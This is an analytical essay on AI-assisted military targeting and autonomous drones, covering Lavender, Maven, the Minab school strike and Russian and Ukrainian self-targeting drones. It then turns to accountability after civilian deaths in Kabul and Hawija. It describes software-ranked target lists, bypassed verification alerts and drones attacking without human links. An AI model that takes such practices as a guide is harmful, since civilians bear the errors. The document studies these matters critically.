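These limits, which commanders set, could matter far more than the error rate. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes on junior militants under a limit of 15. With a 10 per cent error rate, it would target 10 wrong men, while the limit would permit 1,500 other civilian deaths. Most strikes would kill fewer people than the limit allows, but even at a tenth of the limit, 150 relatives and neighbours would die, and a perfectly accurate Lavender would save only the 10 wrongly listed men.

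In a reply printed by The Guardian, the Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine every target independently and that officers assess before each strike whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

The army's reply and the officers' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the Israeli military told journalists it had not vetted Lavender's lists thoroughly, but this came from individual officers and contradicted the army's official position. Nobody outside the army has seen the logs that would show how long a typical check took.

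The army has been more open about the speed of its targeting. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 in a day. According to the army's figures, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, about four times the daily rate of the 2014 war, when it attacked 5,000 to 6,000 in 51 days.

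Software may explain much of that rise, but it does not explain why the army accepted more civilian deaths per strike. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas's attack was still under way, Israeli commanders issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and the limit rarely reached 10. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said they remained lawful.

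The timing of the order suggests that Israel loosened its rules because of the attack rather than because its institutions had weakened, since it had the same courts, parliament and press that afternoon as it had that morning. A study based on annual data might still attribute the looser rules to weaker institutions, because V-Dem no longer classified Israel as a liberal democracy for 2023, the year of the order.

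### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that grew out of the image-recognition project the military had used in Somalia. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, or about 430 a day, almost exactly the rate Israel reported for the first five weeks of the war in Gaza.

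Maven combines data from surveillance, sensors and logistics on one dashboard. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), it suggested targets during planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also helped assess the damage after each strike. Part of Maven ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which sued the Trump administration in March in a dispute over limits on military use.

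Maven sped up the steps between listing a target and striking it, but it did not find 1,000 new targets in a day. The United States had been drawing up plans and target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and its analysts had added hundreds of sites in the weeks before the attack. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that work on lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

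Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. According to the Post, staff usually nominate a target, legal advisers review it and an officer, normally a three-star commander, approves it. But three people familiar with the procedure told the Post that older targets may not have gone through it again before the war began, given its speed and scale.

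Steven Feldstein, who found in his index of AI surveillance that regime type was a poor predictor, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. He also thinks leaders have mistaken the number of targets struck for progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, yet Iran was still fighting in November. A headquarters that processes targets this quickly soon runs out of valuable ones, and the remaining sites offer less military advantage to weigh against harm to any civilians nearby.

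### How a school in Minab became a target

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while classes were in session. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Amnesty International counted 156, and Iranian state media at first reported at least 175. These counts differ less than those from the drone wars because the town had a functioning state and parents came to the rubble to look for their children.

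The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2016 Iran had walled it off and given it separate entrances, and by 2017 a play area was visible on Google Earth. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, which suggests that the missiles hit the locations American planners had selected.

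Officials and journalists have given three main explanations for the Minab school strike. The first is outdated intelligence. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Chennamkulath (2026), some analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but nobody had corrected the main targeting database.

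The second explanation is that commanders ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

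The third explanation is over-reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that Maven had recommended the site for the first day and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Others also play down AI's role. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. David Petraeus, the retired general who loosened the rules on strikes in Afghanistan, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did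 not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

The three explanations are compatible. Outdated data would explain how a school came to be listed as a military site, and the bypassed alerts would explain why nobody removed it. Trust in Maven's ranking could explain why the school was among the first sites hit. Palantir's denial also fits all three, because software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong label. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* suggests that Maven may have "laundered" the old error, giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. If CNN's sources are right, some of the software involved had prompted people to check, so people made the decision to go ahead.

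Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. But faster targeting can multiply such mistakes. Suppose 1 in 200 target records is dangerously out of date. A headquarters that approves 100 targets a day and catches nine in ten of these errors would hit a wrong site about once every 20 days. One that approves 1,000 a day and catches only half because it rushes its checks would hit two or three every day. That rate is 50 times as high, because the second headquarters approves ten times as many targets and misses five times as large a share of the errors.

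The checks are likely to weaken when the volume rises. Laurent Gisel, who heads the legal team on warfare at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault that people tend to trust automated systems, especially when they are tired, stressed or rushed.

Haste is a poor excuse for the Minab strike, however. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a school is a fixed target, which leaves time to check a recent photograph. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and Just Security agrees. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security thinks that a mistake of this kind falls short of a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which requires intent. But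 its analysis assumes that nobody had warned the commanders. If they knew that the intelligence was years old and chose not to check it, their case for an honest mistake is weaker.

By 26 November the Pentagon still had not released its findings on the Iran school strike. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, according to lawmakers cited in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen). Members of Congress demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Cohen's sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this importance. A US official told CNN that the independent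 investigation had replaced it. Almost everything the public knows about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own offices onto the software, or away from the software.

### Human pilots over Kherson

The deadliest drone attacks on civilians in the war between Russia and Ukraine have needed little or no AI. At the southern city of Kherson, the Dnipro river separates Russian and Ukrainian troops. Since July 2024, Russian pilots have flown small drones across the river and attacked pedestrians, cyclists, cars and ambulances. In May 2025, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that these attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. In October 2025, it extended its findings to more than 300 kilometres along the river.

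The commission could infer intent because the drones carry cameras that show the pilot the victim in real time. Russian military units also provided evidence by posting some of the footage on Telegram. Human control protects civilians only if the people in control try to spare them, so a rule requiring a person to approve every attack would not have prevented these killings, in which a person chose each victim.

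Ukraine also flies short-range drones into areas where civilians live. UN human rights monitors recorded 395 civilians killed and more than 2,600 injured by such drones up to April 2025. About 89 per cent of these casualties were in Ukrainian-held territory, and the rest were in Russian-occupied territory, where monitors have no access. If Ukrainian drones had caused as many casualties as Russian ones, monitors would have to have been about eight times as likely to record a casualty in Ukrainian-held territory. That is possible, but the commission's evidence of deliberate Russian attacks makes it more likely that the two sides behaved differently. The commission also investigated Russian allegations against Ukraine but could not reach a conclusion, partly because Russia did not answer its questions.

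Russia and Ukraine are the closest available matched pair, since they use similar drones in the same war. V-Dem puts them in the same class, while Freedom House rates Ukraine Partly Free and Russia Not Free, so whether regime type could explain Ukraine's better record depends on the index. That record also has two other possible explanations. Most people in the occupied areas are Ukrainian citizens, whom any Ukrainian government would have reason to spare. Ukraine also depends on democracies for weapons and money, and Prorok and Appel's research suggests that such partners restrain a state regardless of its own institutions.

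### Drones that choose their own targets

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and both armies jam each other's signals. This gives each a reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that both sides already widely use machine vision for the last stage of an attack, when a drone locks on to a target its operator has chosen. The next step is for drones to select targets themselves.

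The first reported case may have been in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces allied with the internationally recognised government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating convoys of Khalifa Haftar, the Emirati-backed commander. It listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, among the weapons used and described these systems as able to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or that operators had switched on its autonomous mode. The head of STM, which makes the drone, said it cannot attack until an operator presses a button. The evidence from Libya therefore shows at most that a weapon with this capability was used in combat by 2020.

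The evidence from Ukraine is better. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a 2024 Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in which ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets and that, once the drones were launched, everything in the selected area would be dead.

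On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators found that the Molniya drones, about six in all, had cameras but no antennas and had sent no radio signals. Each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer on the fatal drone was not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code that, they said, listed the kinds of object it was trained to attack.

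An operator had apparently programmed the drones to fly to the petrol station, where each would look for propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that one drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. The software may therefore have recognised its intended target correctly, and the three people may have died because the drone flew badly.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The evidence that the drone was autonomous is strong but one-sided, because it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The lack of an antenna is the most persuasive detail, because a drone without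 one cannot take orders by radio. The account of the Bakhmut test comes from people who make such drones and might gain customers by showing that the drones work.

The Ukrainian test became widely known only in June 2026, about two years after it happened, while the Russian strike made international news within seven weeks. The Russian wreckage fell where Ukrainian investigators and foreign reporters could examine it, so the news came out sooner. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine has since begun testing AI systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks, but Russia controls Crimea and decides who can investigate there.

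Neither government has published rules for when such drones may attack. Ukraine has endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military AI that does not require a person to approve each strike, and Russia argues in treaty talks that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Their forces' actions are more informative. The Ukrainian team chose a field at the front where it expected to find only soldiers, while the Russian operators chose a petrol station in a city. Moffett argues that treating all fuel containers as targets probably amounts to a war crime.

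The operator's choice of place matters so much because nobody can notice a last-moment change when a drone has no link. Even the Ukrainian choice has a serious weakness, because a drone that attacks everyone in an area will also attack medics, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender, all of whom the law protects. Kokhanovskyy's description allows no exceptions for them.

### Threat, tempo and cheap computers

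In these wars, regime type corresponds almost exactly to the kind of technology used. The two states that ran large campaigns with targeting software are electoral democracies in V-Dem's classification, and the two whose drones have chosen their own targets are electoral autocracies.

| System | State and V-Dem class | What the software selected | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Men to put on a list | The cut-off score, the civilian limit and each strike |
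| Maven | United States, electoral democracy | Sites to propose, and their order | Approval of each strike |
| Camera drones, Kherson | Russia, electoral autocracy | Nothing | Each victim |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia | Russia, electoral autocracy | The object to hit | The site and type of object |
| Ten-drone test, Bakhmut | Ukraine, electoral autocracy | Each target | The area |

Differences in battlefield conditions make it hard to isolate the effect of regime type. Israel and the United States controlled the air over Gaza and Iran and had little need for drones that could work through heavy jamming, while Russia and Ukraine needed them badly. A comparison that ignored this would suggest that democracies keep people in the decision and autocracies do not. No autocracy has yet fought a publicly documented war with a system like Maven on a similar scale, so nobody can compare how long a Russian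 or Chinese headquarters would spend on each target.

The threat a state faces explains some of the behavior that regime type does not. Israel loosened its limits during the worst attack in its history, and Ukraine began its tests while it was fighting for survival. Downes's work on earlier wars would lead one to expect both. The American case fits less well, because Iran had not attacked the United States on a comparable scale and Washington chose the day the war began. American planners had months to check a list of fixed sites. The rush came from a plan to hit as much as possible before Iran could respond, so a government can create its own time pressure.

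The technology spread to both sides of the war in Ukraine despite efforts to stop it. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson computer in Russia, but Ruberry notes that buyers can get it through resale markets. With large armed drones, by contrast, the United States could threaten to withhold spare parts, and China's entry as a seller changed which regimes owned them. Nobody can attach such conditions to a small computer that anyone can resell. If autonomy becomes this cheap, regime type will predict little about which governments have such weapons, and any differences will be in how they use them.

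The clearest difference in how these states use the systems is whether they attack civilians deliberately. The UN commission found that Russian pilots in Kherson set out to kill civilians, whereas no investigator has shown that American planners knew the building in Minab was a school. Israel cannot be contrasted with Russia in the same way, because a separate UN commission concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejects. Among these four states, the evidence that regime type affects deliberate killing therefore depends heavily on how one judges Israel.

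Israeli officers and American officials described their own side's failings to journalists, whereas the evidence from inside the Russian forces in Kherson was largely footage those forces had published themselves. Disclosure did not quickly change conduct. The United States had struck about 5,500 targets when the press reported its responsibility for Minab on 11 March, and it struck thousands more by the end of the month. President Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections. But the war had also nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers by then, so the losses do not show that voters were punishing the government for killing civilians.

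Of the four cases, only the United States allows a comparison over time. The Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022, and that December Congress wrote one part of it, a specialist centre, into law. The staff cuts that Bloomberg described came after the change of president in 2025, the year V-Dem stopped classing the country as a liberal democracy. This sequence fits the idea that weaker constraints on the executive lead to less care, but it fits equally well with a new president wanting different rules. The centre's legal status could help separate the two explanations, because a president can change policy alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. If the administration dismantled a centre that the law required and Congress could not stop it, weaker constraints would be part of the reason no specialist looked at the school.

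## Secrecy, investigation and punishment after civilian deaths

Nearly nine months after missiles hit the school in Minab, the press had established whose missiles they were, but the Pentagon had published no findings. A government that has killed civilians can disclose that it carried out the strike, investigate who died, acknowledge that they were civilians, compensate the survivors, punish whoever was at fault, and change its rules. It can take some of these steps without taking others. They are listed roughly in order of difficulty for the government, except that changing the rules may be easier than punishing an officer. Rule changes come last because they can protect people the armed forces have not yet harmed.

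### Nineteen days in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, an Islamic State bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and commanders expected another attack. The military said it had destroyed a car bomb, citing large secondary explosions, and had no indications of civilian casualties. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous".

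Matthieu Aikins and other reporters at The New York Times published a different account on 10 September. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and security cameras at his office had filmed him loading containers of water that day. Weapons experts who studied images of the courtyard found no sign of a second large explosion. The missile had killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. On 17 September the head of US Central Command acknowledged that the strike was a mistake.

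An Air Force general then investigated and blamed poor communication between the teams involved and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. But he concluded that nobody had broken the law of armed conflict, and in December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted advice to punish no one. The Pentagon offered the family payments and help leaving Afghanistan.

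The Times later sued for the military's records and published them in January 2023. The records showed that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. The military therefore had strong reason to doubt its account long before reporters disproved it.

Few strikes leave as much evidence as the one that killed Ahmadi, who died in a capital city full of journalists and whose employer had cameras. The best guide to other strikes is *The Civilian Casualty Files*, an archive that Azmat Khan of The New York Times published in December 2021. After years of requests and lawsuits, the newspaper obtained more than 1,300 internal assessments of alleged civilian harm in the air war against Islamic State between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the allegations credible. Its investigators had visited the site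 of a strike in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and the military had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments.

Khan visited more than 100 of the sites. In an earlier investigation of part of northern Iraq, she and Anand Gopal had found that one in five coalition strikes killed a civilian, a rate 31 times as high as the coalition acknowledged. The American military's large, orderly system for investigating harm missed most of it. Still, the Times was able to sue the American government for the evidence and win.

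### Hawija and what the Dutch parliament was told

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. Planners had calculated that no civilians would die. The bombs set off far more explosives than the planners expected, destroying hundreds of buildings and killing at least 70 civilians, some of whom had fled there from other parts of Iraq. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, puts the toll above 85.

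According to PAX's *Ten years after Hawija* (2025), the defence ministry learned the next morning that civilian deaths were likely. On 15 June the minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, received an American report that called an allegation of up to 74 deaths credible, but parliament did not hear of it. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), the Dutch commander had meanwhile ticked "no" on a form asking whether he suspected civilian harm, because he had seen no "hard evidence". His answer mattered legally because Dutch prosecutors must investigate when the form reports a suspicion.

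The broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed the Dutch role in October 2019. Hennis had left office two years earlier over an unrelated accident in Mali. In 2020 parliament voted unanimously for an independent inquiry, and the government assigned it to a commission led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager.

The commission reported in January 2025 that the Dutch had relied entirely on American intelligence, which had missed the large store of explosives. The Netherlands had no lawyer or intelligence officer of its own at the headquarters in Qatar that ran the air campaign. Dutch officers had taken one extra precaution, moving the attack from 9 p.m. to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. The commission also concluded that the cabinet had informed parliament incompletely and incorrectly "time and again" after the attack. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister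 misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) lists what Hennis got wrong, including the type of missions the F-16s flew and the number of civilian casualties.

The ministry had given the inquiry itself false information. The inquiry had asked for years for footage that an F-16 took the morning after the attack, and the ministry replied that someone had judged it irrelevant and recorded over it. In March 2025 the newspaper de Volkskrant quoted an anonymous senior official who found that story implausible. Three days later, according to an addendum to the inquiry's report (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026), the minister telephoned Sorgdrager to say that the footage had turned up at an air base. The video showed that the explosion had flattened the industrial zone and wrecked parts of the neighbouring residential districts.

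A separate inquiry found no sign that anyone had hidden the video on purpose and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving, according to *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Investigators thus appear to have been misled unintentionally, but Sorgdrager's commission still concluded that the ministry's conduct had obstructed parliament's democratic control to an unacceptable degree.

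The Netherlands has since taken most of the steps toward accountability. The cabinet apologised in March 2025, and the defence minister repeated the apology in Hawija in January 2026. The ministry must now tell parliament within a week when it opens an internal investigation into suspected civilian deaths, and it runs a website where outsiders can report harm. It also plans to add a lawyer and an intelligence expert to the team that approves each Dutch strike.

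Compensation has gone less well. The government spent about 4.4 million euros on community projects, which the commission called too little and too late. It has refused to pay individuals, arguing in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025) that after ten years it is almost impossible to establish who lost what. The government itself caused much of that delay. In June 2026 a new minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, added that individual payments might set a precedent, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). But the state had already compensated Basim Razzo, one of the few survivors of a Dutch strike in Mosul that killed four civilians. It also agreed to pay damages for a 2007 bombing in Afghanistan after losing in court, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment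 for Victims* (2023).

Survivors of the Hawija bombing have sued the Dutch state too. In January 2024 the court ordered the state to supply documents supporting its claim that the military could not have known civilians would be hit, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*. The case was still open when the foundation last updated its page.

### Why democracies can keep strikes secret

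The Netherlands has a free press and an assertive parliament, yet its role in the Hawija strike stayed secret for four years. In *Overt Peace, Covert War?* (2010), Alexander Downes and Mary Lauren Lilley examined a more deliberate kind of secrecy in the American campaign against Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende. They argue that covert action lets leaders escape the restraints on which democratic peace theory depends, because they don't need consent for an operation they never announce and face no debate over it.

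Michael Colaresi is more hopeful. In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), he argues that governments need some secrecy to protect the public, but the public can't tell whether they are using it for that purpose or to hide failure. He proposes oversight after the fact, through freedom of information laws that cover security matters, legislative committees with real powers, and legal protection for the press. In *A Boom with Review* (2012), he found that democracies with stronger institutions of this kind did better in international disputes. These institutions vary widely among democracies, so a variable that records only whether a state is democratic will miss important differences in oversight.

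The risk of exposure deters a minister from concealing a careless strike only if the truth is likely enough to emerge while the minister is in office. Suppose a minister who admits the strike loses 10 points of standing, while one who conceals it loses 30 if the truth emerges during the minister's term and nothing if it emerges later. If the chance of exposure in office is 50 per cent, the average loss from concealment is 15 points, so the minister is better off admitting the strike. If the chance is 20 per cent, the average loss is 6 points, and the minister is better off staying silent.

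Courts do not always help. In March 2011 an American drone strike killed Noor Khan's father and about 40 other people at a gathering of elders in Datta Khel, Pakistan. Khan asked the courts in London to rule on whether British intelligence officers who passed on target locations might be committing a crime. The government would neither confirm nor deny that officers had passed on locations. The Court of Appeal refused to hear the claim in January 2014, partly because a ruling would have amounted to condemning another state's acts. In 2015 Britain killed one of its own citizens, Reyaad Khan, with a drone in Syria. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated, but the government withheld the papers ministers had seen when they authorised the strike.

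British law would also keep that committee from examining an operation still under way. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) scored six democratic oversight bodies on their legal access to secrets, power to compel evidence, use of closed sessions, power to publish findings, and remit over AI and cyber operations. They then asked which of the six could lawfully be told, within 72 hours of approval, that the government had authorised an autonomous cyber operation.

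| Oversight body | Could it lawfully receive the report? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Yes, for covert action | Military cyber operations follow other rules |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | No | The prime minister must agree that the operation is over |
| Australian intelligence committee | No | The law excludes particular operations |
| French intelligence delegation | No | The law withholds current operations and the orders behind them |
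| German control panel | Partly, at best | Its remit excludes the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | No | It has no right to classified briefings |

Malik and colleagues explain the pattern as a bargain in which legislators gained access to secrets by promising not to second-guess operations in progress. Their scores reflect their own reading of the statutes and concern cyber weapons, so they can't be applied directly to drones. American law treats the two differently. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive operation, such as an attempt to kill a particular person, but only has to brief Congress on cyber operations once a quarter. An autonomous cyber attack could therefore begin and end before any legislator heard of it.

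One proposal would build on Canadian law, which lets a minister delay a review of a current operation but requires the minister to give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends. It would also let legislators question, in closed session, the technical staff who reviewed the operation inside the government, since a false story is harder to keep up under questioning than in a written summary. The Hawija case supports questioning staff directly, because the Dutch parliament was entitled to answers and received wrong ones.

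### American rules that come and go

President Barack Obama ordered American agencies in July 2016 to publish a yearly count of strikes outside war zones and of the people killed in them. The order covered both the CIA and the armed forces. The government published figures for 2016 and then stopped, and in March 2019 President Donald Trump revoked the reporting requirement. The order's provisions on investigating harm and offering condolences stayed in place. Congress had passed its own law requiring a yearly report on civilian casualties, but only from the Pentagon, so the government no longer had to report the CIA's strikes publicly.

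The Kabul strike and the Times files led to the most ambitious reform. In August 2022 Austin issued a plan that placed civilian-harm specialists in military headquarters, set common standards for investigations and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In its 2025 letter, the Dutch ministry called the plan an example for the Netherlands. By then the new American administration was already moving to dismantle it. Only Congress can abolish the centre, but by the time of the war with Iran, staff cuts had left little of it beyond its legal existence.

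Rules on autonomous weapons also depend heavily on the executive. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it, although Congress has asked to be told of changes. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

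A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026 would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (July 2026) welcomed moves in the Senate to restrict military AI but judged that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 a limit on military AI came instead from a supplier, Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued.

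Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that its designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it could not order agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid its own contractors from doing unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

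On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a designation under a different law. The court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that contractors may now be more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

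People who care about accountability can reasonably take either side. Voters did not elect Anthropic, and a company that decides how an army may fight is making a decision that belongs to elected officials. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that states need private firms' expertise but benefit less from it the more tightly they control the firms. Johansen and Kruck expect regulation to be hardest when technology changes fast and rivalry between states is intense, which describes 2026 well.

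The case for Anthropic is that a supplier may be the only outsider who knows what the software can do. If the government can punish suppliers for objecting in public, legislators and voters lose a source of warnings. The dispute also shows an advantage of democracy, since a company took the defence department to court in wartime and won one of two rulings.

### What outsiders can do about autocracies

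Victims of an autocracy's strikes can rarely get access to its courts or records, but autocrats do sometimes investigate. In August 2018 the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen bombed a bus and killed dozens of schoolchildren. It first defended the attack as legitimate. Three weeks later, after an international outcry and pressure from the United States, which supplied it with weapons, the coalition's own investigators admitted mistakes.

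Two airliner shootdowns allow a closer comparison. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people aboard, although the ship's advanced radar system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing. The United States published an inquiry within two months and later paid the families $61.8 million, but it punished nobody. In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. It denied responsibility for three days, until videos and foreign intelligence made the denial untenable. In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces and sentenced one commander to 13 years in prison. Many of the victims' families called the trial a sham that protected more senior officers.

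| Case | Disclosure | Investigation | Acknowledgement | Compensation | Punishment | Rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, 2021 (United States) | Same day | Yes | After 19 days | Offered | None | 2022 plan, later cut back |
| Hawija, 2015 (Netherlands) | After 4 years | Yes | After 4 years | Community projects only | No prosecution | Yes |
| Jamaame, 2025 (United States) | Strike announced | None published | None | None known | None known | None known |
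| Tudun Biri, 2023 (Nigeria) | Within days | Yes | Within days | Promised | Court martial of two announced | None known |
| Airliner, 2020 (Iran) | After 3 days | Yes | After 3 days | Offered | Ten convicted | None known |
| Kherson, from 2024 (Russia) | Footage posted by units | None known | None | None known | None known | None known |

Regime type does not predict punishment in these cases. An autocracy can easily jail junior officers because its courts follow orders, while a democracy has to prove a crime, and honest mistakes are usually not crimes. Democracies have the advantage that their courts, legislatures and newspapers can obtain records years later. That advantage varies, since no comparable records about Jamaame have yet emerged.

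When a government will not investigate itself, outsiders have to rely on foreign reporters, UN inquiries and the International Criminal Court. UN inquiries depend on the votes of states, and in October 2021 the UN Human Rights Council voted 21 to 18 to end its investigation of the war in Yemen after lobbying by Saudi Arabia. The International Criminal Court can act without a state's consent if the crime happened in a country that is a member or has accepted its jurisdiction. It has issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity supply, and for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. The court has no police, and none of these men is in custody.

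The court also defers to states that genuinely investigate their own forces, which gives democracies some protection. In December 2020 its prosecutor closed an examination of British conduct in Iraq because she could not conclude that Britain was shielding anyone from prosecution, although she had found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes against detainees. British investigations had produced almost no prosecutions. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

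### Revealing harm and preventing it

Democracies have done more to reveal civilian deaths than to prevent them. After the strikes in Kabul and Hawija, officials had good reason to suspect within hours that civilians had been killed, but the facts became public because journalists uncovered them. Internal reporting systems worked least well at the most important step, when someone had to record that civilians might be dead.

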